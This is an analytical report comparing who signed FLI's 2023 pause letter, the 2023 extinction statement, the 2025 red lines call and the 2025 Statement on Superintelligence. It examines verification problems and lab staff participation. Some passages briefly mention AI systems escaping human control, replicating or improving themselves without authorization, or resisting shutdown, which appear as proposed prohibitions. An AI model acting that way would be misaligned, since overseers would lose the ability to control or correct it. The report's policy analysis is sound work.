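# Who signed the 2023 pause letter and who signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

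## The two texts and what a signature can show

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit in Campbell, California, that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, especially artificial intelligence. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and two colleagues founded it in 2014. Since 2015 it has collected signatures for open letters on nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and AI. Its *FLI Open Letters* indexes them.

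FLI asked for part of AI development to stop in two of these letters, the pause letter of March 2023 and the Statement on Superintelligence (the 2025 statement) of October 2025. Both lists of signatories are public, so anyone can check whether a given safety researcher (someone who studies how to keep advanced AI reliable and under human control), lab employee or organization signed one, both or neither. Comparing the lists can help show whether the same people support halting AI development year after year, or whether people who withheld support in 2023 now back it.

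### What the signers asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit and strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". To support its case, the letter said "That point is now" in response to OpenAI's earlier statement that independent review before training might become important at some point.

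The 2023 letter's request was narrower than much of the debate about it suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days after the letter, explained that AI research in general would continue, that products already on the market would stay there, and that only "a very small pool of actors" could train models more powerful than GPT-4. The institute had no settled definition of "more powerful than GPT-4" and suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. It also admitted that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months.

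The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in". A paragraph of context above the sentence defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the page carries a later date), instead has "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at three quarters of such tasks would therefore meet the press release's definition but not the statement's.

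| | Pause letter (March 2023) | 2025 statement (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What is to stop | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | No end date |
| Who enforces it | The labs, verifiably; governments if the labs do not act quickly | Nobody named |
| What lifts it | The end of the pause, by which time labs should have audited safety protocols | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
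| Effect on current models | Existing models stay in use; larger training runs stop | None, on the ordinary reading |

In October 2025, an AI company could follow the Statement on Superintelligence more easily than the pause letter. To comply with the pause letter, it would have had to delay its next large training run. No company yet had a system that outperformed all humans at essentially everything, so a company could respect the statement's proposed prohibition and keep training and selling its models as before.

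The 2025 statement is stricter than the 2023 letter on duration, though, because its prohibition has no end date. Its two conditions are hard to meet and even harder to check, since FLI named no body that could declare a scientific consensus and set no level of support that would count as buy-in. FLI published the statement with a US poll in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. In the press release, Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who did not choose the status quo as opposed to a race.

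The prohibition has no fixed length, so FLI also loses an argument it used in 2023. Critics of a pause say that other countries would catch up, and FLI replied in its FAQ that six months is too short for that. An open-ended prohibition needs a different reply. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, accepts this in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, and argues that any US ban must come with an international policy, beginning with bilateral agreements. He also reports attempts to supply the enforcement that the statement leaves out, including a UK bill that Alex Sobel MP introduced on 8 September 2026 and legislation that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced.

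The word "development" in the statement can be read two ways, so people with quite different policies in mind could sign it. If it means building a system that meets the definition of superintelligence, the ban doesn't affect current work. If it means working toward such a system, the ban might cover a good deal of current work, since the context paragraph notes that many leading companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence within the decade. FLI seems to have intended the narrow reading. Hardin writes that the signers want controllable AI tools "rather than slowing down AI development", and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signer, says in the same release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". But Tegmark says there that experts "want to ban it".

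Even on the narrow reading, current work is getting closer to what the statement would prohibit. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in autumn 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving". He was forecasting what coming models could do, and an executive's forecast is weak evidence of when superintelligence will arrive. If he is right, though, the prohibition would soon restrict the work of signers' employers, which it would not have done in 2025. FLI has already turned to current practice. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026), FLI's director of policy, asks for limits now on the use of AI to build better AI.

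Both texts express a halt position, meaning support for stopping or prohibiting a class of AI development until stated conditions are met. In the pause letter the condition is mostly that a set time passes, although its most quoted sentence is that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". Pacing means slowing frontier development on purpose, or building the means to do so, without prohibiting anything. Miotti treats halting and pacing as rival positions and says that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Endorsing pacing therefore does not amount to endorsing either FLI text.

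### Dates and totals

FLI's web pages date the pause letter 22 March 2023 and the statement 22 September 2025, but neither is the release date. The press covered the pause letter on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories and *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, reprinted the text. FLI's FAQ mentions an embargo that broke early on social media, so some people saw the letter before FLI intended. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gives 22 October as the statement's release date. The earlier dates may be when FLI set up the pages, but FLI does not explain them.

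Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried* that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication and collected their signatures in advance. The opening list therefore consisted of people who had agreed to FLI's request, and a researcher missing from it may never have been invited.

In August 2026 FLI's pages showed 31,810 signatures for the pause letter and 134,015 for the 2025 statement, a little over four times as many. The larger number is in doubt, because the statement's own website showed only 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The website's total is consistent with earlier counts. FLI reported more than 15,000 signatures on the day of release, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, later reported more than 50,000, and FLI reported about 65,000 by the time of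 the newsletter. The 134,015 figure was already on FLI's pages in June 2026 and had not changed by August, which suggests that someone typed it in once. FLI does not explain what it includes.

The pause letter has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. Struckman and Kupiec report over 50,000 signatures within two months, well above the total that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) shows today. Vetting probably explains some of the difference. FLI says that every published signature passes an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. Only some are marked "verified", which means that FLI has either contacted the person directly or found a public declaration online.

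Whichever totals are right, readers can learn almost nothing about safety researchers from them, because anyone with an email address can sign. Struckman and Kupiec cite an estimate from *Time* magazine that only 80 to 120 people in the world worked full-time on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) in early 2023. If all 120 had signed the pause letter, they would make up less than 0.4% of its current total. Press coverage, celebrity names and partner petitions such as Ekō's drive that total, which could double or halve without any of these researchers doing anything.

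### Four possible records

A person could have signed both texts, only the 2023 letter, only the 2025 statement, or neither. Two hypotheses about the field imply different distributions of these four outcomes. Under the stable factions hypothesis, the same people support positions in favor of a halt over time, and the same people decline to. Under the migration hypothesis, people who declined in 2023 have since adopted such positions.

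| Record | Under stable factions | Under migration |
|---|---|---|
| Signed both | Most of the 2023 signers | Most of the 2023 signers |
| Only 2023 | Few | Few |
| Only 2025 | Few | Many |
| Neither | Most of those who did not sign in 2023 | Far fewer of them |

The first two rows are the same under both hypotheses, so a long list of people who signed both texts, however eminent, does not help distinguish them. We can distinguish them only by looking at what people who did not sign in 2023 did in 2025.

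Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 40 people, 10 signed both texts, 2 signed only in 2023, 12 signed only in 2025 and 16 signed neither. Of the 28 who did not sign the first text, 12 signed the second, or 43%. Of the 12 who signed the first, 2 did not sign the second, or 17%. That would look like migration. If instead 2 people had signed only in 2025 and 26 had signed neither, the 43% would fall to 7% and the factions would look stable. A large group who signed only in 2023 would fit neither hypothesis and would point to a retreat from halting.

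The calculation needs a panel, a fixed list of people and groups to look up in both years. Without one, a researcher who was an undergraduate in 2023 and signed in 2025 would count as a convert. Drawing the panel from the 2025 signers would almost guarantee a finding of migration, because everyone on it would have signed that year.

### What a name on the list is worth

The test depends on people who did not sign, and the lists don't show why. Someone missing from the pause letter may have rejected it, but they may also have agreed with it but disliked one paragraph, thought open letters useless, worked for a company whose main project the letter would have stopped, or never received the request. An absence counts as a refusal only if the person has said they declined, preferably with a reason.

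Signing is better evidence of a person's views than not signing, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, wrote to 143 early signers of the pause letter, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Of two computer scientists who signed, Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. These signers mostly wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

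The signers' policy views varied even more. James Koppel told the students that nobody can safely develop systems beyond GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity is reason enough not to try. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not "want OpenAI (or any other company) to stop doing what it's doing". Both are counted equally as signers of a letter asking OpenAI to stop. The study is a course paper without peer review, and its sample leans toward MIT and toward people willing to talk, so it cannot show how common Perilli's view was. It does establish that a person could sign the pause letter without wanting a halt.

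FLI says in its FAQ that people falsely and maliciously added others' names to the pause letter before its official release. The form under the letter was still open in August 2026, so a name there now may have been added later than 2023. A verified mark or a public declaration from the time is safer evidence that someone signed than the name alone.

The new signatures in 2025 are the hardest to interpret, because migration would produce them but so would several other things. A researcher who thought in 2023 that models slightly larger than GPT-4 were harmless, but that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, had good reason to decline the first letter and sign the second without changing their mind. Someone who has left an AI company can say things that were awkward to say while working there, and someone who has joined one may fall silent. Interests also differed, since a pause above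 GPT-4 in 2023 would have bound the leading companies but not those behind them. Fortune reported that the first signatories included the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, whose companies would have given up little under the pause, whatever their motives for signing.

A person's stated reason for declining to sign in 2023 can help show whether a 2025 signature reflects a changed mind. If the reason applies equally to the 2025 text, such as that governments should not prohibit lines of research, the signature is good evidence of a change. If the reason was that GPT-4's immediate successors posed little danger, that objection doesn't apply to the 2025 statement, and the person could have signed it without changing their mind.

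## March and April 2023: who signed the pause letter and who declined

People added false names to the pause letter before its official release, including Sam Altman's. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* that the name of Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared briefly on the list and then vanished. The Guardian also identified false entries for Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

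The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reacted within hours. On the morning of 29 March, a commenter on Stein-Perlman (2023), *FLI open letter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that nobody had verified the signatures but noted that FLI had since added an email check. Two days later, FLI wrote that it had improved its process and that all signatories "on top of the list" were genuine. This assurance did not cover the thousands further down.

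The names at the top of the list are therefore the most reliable. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, on an electronics trade site, reprints some of them with their job titles. *List of Signatories in the Letter*, a blog post, has about 1,340 entries. It is unofficial and contains errors, such as listing the chief executive of Getty Images twice and giving one signer the biography of a retired US senator.

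In their 2023 interview study of the letter's signers, Struckman and Kupiec thank 26 of them by name, and 22 of those appear in the blog copy. Altman, Xi and LeCun are not in the copy, so the blogger probably copied the list after FLI had cleaned it. The copy looks like a real early version, but it lacks four known signers, so a person missing from it may still have signed. An entry that appears only in the copy needs a second source before it counts as confirmed.

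### Researchers

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were the most important researchers to sign, because they also helped with the text. Bengio is a Turing Award winner who founded Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. FLI says that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several nonprofits and experts such as Bengio and Russell, and that the other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* confirms Bengio's signature. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, also signed his own organization's letter.

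Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University known for criticizing language models, also signed. The Decoder, an AI news site, listed him as a signer alongside Bengio and Russell. His signature shows that people could want a pause without being impressed by GPT-4. The interview study confirms that several senior computer scientists signed, including Andrew Barto, who helped found reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results).

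The blog copy is the only evidence here that David Krueger of Cambridge and Roman Yampolskiy, two academics who work on AI safety, signed the letter. It also lists independent alignment researchers and doctoral students, many of whom gave no employer.

Signers are a poor guide to how much of the field supported the letter. The letter's first footnote gives a fairer sample. In it, FLI cited twelve books and papers as evidence that AI poses profound risks. FLI chose these works for their content, so their authors had no particular reason to be signers. Three of the twelve lead authors are in the copy: Russell, Tegmark and Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford. The other nine include Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made the subject widely known, and Dan Hendrycks, Joe Carlsmith and Richard Ngo, who had all written about AI systems escaping human control.

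Excluding Russell, who advised on the letter, and Tegmark, who runs FLI, one of the remaining ten authors is listed. The sample is small, the copy is incomplete, and three of the nine missing authors worked for OpenAI or DeepMind. Even so, many people whose work FLI relied on to make its case seem not to have signed the letter.

### Safety organizations

FLI collected the names of individuals, and the affiliation printed after a name shows where the person worked, not that the employer agreed. The clearest example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment. The blog copy lists its executive director, Nate Soares, as a signer, but its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign and explained why in a magazine article.

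The table gives the safety and policy groups whose leaders or staff appear among the signers.

| Organization | Signer and role in March 2023 | Evidence besides the blog copy |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director | EMSNow |
| The Future Society, AI policy | Nicolas Miailhe, founder and president | EMSNow |
| Center for Humane Technology | Tristan Harris, executive director | EMSNow |
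| Center for AI and Digital Policy | Marc Rotenberg, president | EMSNow |
| Conjecture, an alignment company | Connor Leahy, chief executive | Fortune |
| MIRI | Nate Soares, executive director | Indirect |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Mark Nitzberg, executive director | None |
| Epoch, research on AI trends | Jaime Sevilla, director | None |
| SaferAI | Siméon Campos, founder | None |
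| Centre for the Governance of AI | Elizabeth Seger and two colleagues, research staff | None |

The evidence for Soares is indirect. It comes from a commenter under Stein-Perlman's post who backed the letter "mostly for reasons that Nate states" elsewhere. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI is also in the copy, listed as Conjecture's head of strategy and governance.

No one in the copy listed Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center or the Center for AI Safety as an employer, although the Center for AI Safety organized the extinction statement two months later. Redwood and the Alignment Research Center did technical work on making advanced models safe and had close professional ties to the labs. Most groups in the table worked on policy, forecasting or public advocacy. This could mean that technical groups were more reluctant to call for a halt, but their staff might also have signed without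 naming an employer, as many people in the copy did.

### Lab staff

Three alignment researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, signed near the top of the list: research scientists Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, and senior research scientist Zachary Kenton. EMSNow's reprint gives their roles, and The Decoder also reported three DeepMind signers. Krakovna co-founded FLI, so her signature is weak evidence of how lab staff with no link to the institute viewed the letter. Kenton's and Kumar's signatures are better evidence. A pause would have stopped their own employer's largest training runs, so signing was riskier for them than for a professor.

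The Decoder and Perrigo also counted a Google employee outside DeepMind, probably Nancy Chang, whom the blog copy lists as a research scientist. The copy also lists three Google software engineers, three people at Meta and several at Microsoft. The most senior by title is Christopher Reardon, Meta's head of design for responsible AI. None of these entries has a second source.

Perrigo reported that no OpenAI employee had signed when his article appeared. Nobody in the blog copy gave OpenAI or Anthropic as their employer. The copy also doesn't include Geoffrey Hinton, who was still at Google, Daniel Kokotajlo, who was at OpenAI, or the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

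None of the heads of the three leading labs signed. On the day of release, Fortune reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. In April, Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and objected that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. A draft that circulated before release did describe GPT-5 as currently in training, but FLI's final text doesn't mention it. Some early signers may therefore have agreed to a slightly different letter from the one FLI published.

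Altman's complaint was about where and how to pause, so it doesn't rule out a pause of some kind. FLI guessed in its FAQ that the companies privately "would like a pause, but might feel competitive pressure" to continue, and said that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Nothing Altman said in April confirms that guess. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reports that he signed the extinction statement in May, but the statement contained no request for OpenAI to stop anything.

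Critics of the executives who did sign pointed especially to Elon Musk, who had incorporated an AI company of his own on 9 March.

### What the early signers wanted

For their interview study, Struckman and Kupiec wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory at MIT. They asked for half-hour interviews and offered two questionnaires to people who didn't have time. About a quarter responded. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired professors, active researchers, lawyers and company heads. All of them approved how the paper represents them, which makes misquotation unlikely but also gave them a chance to improve on the reasons they first gave.

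Some of them did want the pause. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be "a particularly wise decision" to step back. One anonymous signer could not think of a time in history when a six-month cooling-off period would have made the adoption of a technology worse. But few expected to get the pause, and they hoped for different effects. Reiner thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious, and he believed they had in fact slowed down, though he admitted this was impossible to know. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, was trying to reach regulators. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, said he would be satisfied with public attention even if the moratorium failed.

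The signers' fears were also different from FLI's. A large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic expectations. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Moshe Vardi, who wanted to deal with present dangers. The interviewees talked more about the following:

- misinformation, and fraud using cloned voices
- people becoming attached to chatbots
- the loss of creative and office jobs
- the power of a few companies

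A minority, including James Koppel, worried mainly about extinction. Signatories shared the belief that AI development was going too fast and that the free market could not be trusted to manage it.

They disagreed about what to do instead. Vardi, Phillip Isola of MIT and an anonymous respondent raised the idea, with varying certainty, of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Isola also said he'd be more comfortable if development took place only in a research setting. Barto wanted strong regulation of industry that left research alone. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, wanted to restrict public access to the largest models and suggested it might be possible to cap the size of models trained for certain domains.

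Barto's condition is hard to reconcile with the 2025 statement's call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, because developing it would be research. A signer who was worried about phishing emails and unemployment in 2023 had no strong reason to sign a text about machines that outperform everyone at everything, so their absence from the 2025 list doesn't mean they had stopped wanting AI development to slow down.

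Because of its sample, the study probably overstates how much FLI's views differed from its supporters'. Professors near the top of the list were easy to find and email, and FLI had approached many of them. People who signed later, after seeing the letter in the news, may have been more worried about extinction. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who said under Stein-Perlman's post that he had signed, argued that American companies were imposing an existential risk on the other 96% of humanity without their consent. He is one person on a forum where such views are common, so his example doesn't settle the question either.

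### Why others declined

Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone. He declined to sign because he thought the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it", as he wrote in TIME on the day of its release. He also wrote that he respected the signers and that a six-month moratorium would be better than none.

Yudkowsky argued that the letter set the wrong threshold. FLI had written about "human-competitive" systems, whereas he thought the danger comes when AI becomes smarter than humans. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance which training run will produce such a system, so a lab could cross a critical line without noticing. If that's right, a pause that ends on a fixed date does little good unless someone has learned by then how to make the next system safe. He thought this might take decades,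 so he wanted governments to enforce an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, even at some risk of nuclear war. Business Insider gives the title of his article as "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

Yudkowsky did not sign in 2023, but he favored a stronger halt than almost anyone who did. If he signed a later text, comparing signatures alone would make him look like a convert to a view he already held.

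Other researchers thought the pause would do harm. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, called the six-month moratorium a "terrible idea" on Twitter. He thought better models would help people in education and health care, and that only governments could enforce a pause, which would set a bad precedent for government intervention. LeCun wrote that he had not signed the letter and added, "I disagree with its premise." In April the two men held an online discussion to argue against the pause. LeCun accepted regulation of AI products but opposed regulation of research and development. His objection applies at least as strongly to the 2025 statement, so his signature on it would have been good evidence that he had changed his mind.

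Many AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers, rejected the letter for its framing. The first work in FLI's footnote is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. All four responded with a joint statement against the letter, arguing that AI is already causing harm because of what companies choose to do, and that talk of powerful "digital minds" distracts from this. Gebru and others objected that the letter amplified "some futuristic, dystopian sci-fi scenario" at the expense of current problems. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar complaint in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*.

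FLI replied in its FAQ that people can be concerned about both present and future harms, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against present harms. Two of the letter's four rhetorical questions are about propaganda and lost jobs, and the letter also calls for watermarking and liability for harm caused by AI. The critics objected to the other two questions, which are about nonhuman minds replacing us and the loss of control of civilization.

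Judging by the interviews, signers and non-signers in 2023 did not divide cleanly into people who feared advanced AI and people who feared its present uses. Vardi, who signed, was worried about polarization and the effects of automation on workers. Gebru, who did not, had written about the harms of language models for years before the letter came out. Their worries overlapped a good deal, but they disagreed about whether to sign a text that contained FLI's view of the future. Vardi was willing to do so for the sake of publicity.

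Other doubters agreed with FLI about the danger but questioned the tactics. Under Stein-Perlman's post, one commenter expected far more political will to regulate AI in the coming years and was wary of spending reputation now on something that might not be well thought through. Others reported that some people feared the letter would look like "crying wolf", or objected that six months was too short to develop the safety methods it asked for. Defenders replied that waiting for a perfect letter would be a mistake because it is hard to get people to sign the same kind of letter twice. Most of these commenters were not well-known researchers, and several supported the letter despite their reservations.

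LeCun did not sign, and neither did one academic who agreed with only part of the letter. The academic wished that FLI had let people sign with comments, and said they might have signed with caveats if it had.

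## May 2023 to September 2025: the extinction statement and the call for red lines

The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement on 30 May 2023, nine weeks after the pause letter. In its single sentence, the signers agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Sam Altman both signed it. Yudkowsky had refused to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little, and Altman had complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause.

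### The extinction statement

David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested publishing a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a longer letter. On the web page for the *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety gives two reasons for the project. People found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and the center wanted to make that easier. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, so that each would know that the others did too.

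Nobody who signed the sentence agreed to slow a training run, support a law or pay for research. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't supply a policy either, since governments handle those two dangers in very different ways. Altman could consistently sign while planning OpenAI's next model, and Yudkowsky could consistently sign while asking governments to shut down all large training runs. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails, new institutions and global action, but the signatories had endorsed only the sentence.

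The center verified signatories by email or personal contact. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) added its email check only after false names appeared on the pause letter, so an early name on the center's list is better evidence that the person signed than an early name on the pause letter.

The heads of the three leading labs signed the extinction statement: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. None of them had signed the pause letter. DeepMind had become Google DeepMind that April, when it merged with another Google team. Yoshua Bengio, who had helped with the pause letter, also signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google earlier in May.

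Many of their employees signed too. The center's page lists 29 people at OpenAI, 15 at Anthropic (two of whom also had university posts) and more than 50 at Google DeepMind. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the heads of alignment teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Jan Leike and Rohin Shah. In the early copy of the pause letter's list, nobody gave OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. The center kept adding names to the extinction statement after its release, so some of these people may have signed later, but the press release already included executives from all three companies.

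Meta was the exception. The press release noted that none of its leaders had signed, although a research scientist and a marketing director at the company are on the list. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who had argued publicly against the pause, signed neither the letter nor the statement. Neither did Timnit Gebru, who criticized both. She objected to the statement because some of the people warning about AI had put billions of dollars into building it.

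Many others signed the extinction statement but are missing from the copy of the pause letter's list. Hendrycks and Joe Carlsmith are among them, though they wrote two of the works that FLI cited as evidence of danger. So is Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, a technical group none of whose staff appear in that copy. If these researchers did stay off the letter, it was not because they thought the risk was negligible.

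People could sign the statement without thinking extinction likely, though. They might still want governments to work on preventing it, or sign for the publicity, as Moshe Vardi had done with the pause letter. Vardi, who had not expected doomsday when he signed the letter, is on the center's list. So are Andrew Barto, Phillip Isola and Benjamin Rosman, who also took part in the interview study, where only a minority worried mainly about extinction.

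Other critics suspected that the companies wanted publicity, or regulation that would suit them. The signatures alone can't show whether they were right. A chief executive gave up nothing by signing, so his signature is weak evidence that he would accept a restriction. The company's commercial benefit is a somewhat less convincing explanation for why dozens of researchers below him signed.

Even people who signed both 2023 texts did not use the second to renew the call for a pause. Bengio explained his fears to the broadcaster DW in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* and recommended more technical and political research on AI safety.

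### The call for red lines

The next widely signed text, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, appeared on 22 September 2025, a month before the 2025 statement. Its signers urged governments to reach an international agreement on "red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organizers define a red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behavior of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances.

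The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI ran the campaign. Nicolas Miailhe, who founded The Future Society, and Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley center, had both signed the pause letter. According to the launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), more than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations had signed the call. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced it at the United Nations that morning.

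The organizers did not say where the lines should be, but their website gives examples, such as bans on letting AI decide on a nuclear launch and on deploying systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. Two others would restrict development itself by prohibiting anyone from building systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization, or systems that nobody could immediately shut down after losing control of them.

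Someone who endorsed either of those two would support a limited kind of halt. But according to the website, the campaign does not endorse any specific red lines, and its answers may not reflect every signatory's views. A signer could want only a ban on autonomous weapons. Signing the call therefore shows support for binding limits of some kind, which signing the extinction statement did not, but it doesn't show support for halting AI development.

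It also does not mention extinction. It lists dangers including engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and warns that humans may find it increasingly difficult to control AI. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, one person was disappointed by the omission, and another replied that extinction might be too vague a risk for such a call. The pause letter had both named the most extreme danger and requested a particular action. The 2023 extinction statement requests no particular action, and the 2025 call requests a treaty without naming that danger.

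The deadline was ambitious, since the organizers' own timetable had governments only opening negotiations, or inviting them through a UN resolution, by the end of 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, predicted in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* that turning the words into action would be hard. Days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

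### Lab staff who signed the call

News reports picked out the signatures from inside the industry. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), an AFP report, mentioned scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The campaign's home page and its fuller list, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, give names and employers. As they stood in May 2026, and leaving out former employees, they include 33 people at the three leading labs:

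- **Anthropic, 9:** Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer; Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests the company's alignment work; Fabien Roger, Daniel Ziegler, Johannes Gasteiger, Euan Ong, Kshitij Sachan, Mike Lambert and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler.
- **OpenAI, 6:** Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist; Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder; Dan Mossing, who leads research on the inner workings of models; Leo Gao, Gabriel Wu and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe.
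- **Google DeepMind, 18:** these include Ian Goodfellow, who invented a well-known method for generating images, and the safety researchers Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton, Mary Phuong, Alexander Turner and Jonathan Richens. Several others are software engineers.

About a dozen more people work elsewhere at Google. Nearly all 33 seem to have signed by the launch, since 28 are listed under "Initial Signatories" and Clinton, Zaremba and Goodfellow appear in the launch release. Pachocki's signature is undated. The remaining DeepMind engineer, Dmitry Nikulin, is in the general list, so he may have joined later. The organizers say they review every submission and send a confirmation email.

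Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are not on the list. None of their companies signed as an organization, and the employees who signed did so as individuals. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, did sign as an organization.

| Employer | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Red lines call (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 29 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 15 | 9 |
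| Google DeepMind | 3 | More than 50 | 18 |

The table's first column relies on press reports and an unofficial copy, and the other two include some people who may have signed months after the release. The Center for AI Safety also wanted AI scientists, while the red lines organizers were keen to reach diplomats, economists and former ministers. The fall from the second column to the third is therefore poor evidence that lab staff had become less worried, and the zeros in the first column are more informative.

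### What the wording explains

No leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic signed the pause letter, but several signed the extinction statement nine weeks later. Their beliefs about AI probably didn't change much in that time. The most natural explanation seems to be that the letter asked for a halt that would have stopped their next training run, while the statement asked for the risk to be made a priority without requiring them to stop anything. FLI may also have approached different people than the center did, and once Altman and Amodei had signed the extinction statement, their employees could sign it without contradicting their employers.

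The red lines call shows that lab staff will also sign a text that makes a demand, even when their chief executives don't. But this demand was easy for them to accept for at least two reasons. It was addressed to governments rather than to the labs, and it was close to what the labs had already promised. The organizers point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks with their own thresholds, and that under OpenAI's, the company will "halt further development" of a model above a critical level of cyber-offense capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. An OpenAI employee who signed the call could have been asking governments to hold every company to a rule that OpenAI had already set for itself.

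According to the red lines organizers, more than a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in early 2026 asking the two companies to refuse mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as Anthropic had done in a dispute with the US Department of War. The letter concerned what customers may do with a model, so the companies could have agreed to it without slowing any training. Lab staff's reluctance in 2023 may therefore have had less to do with criticizing an employer than with stopping its main project.

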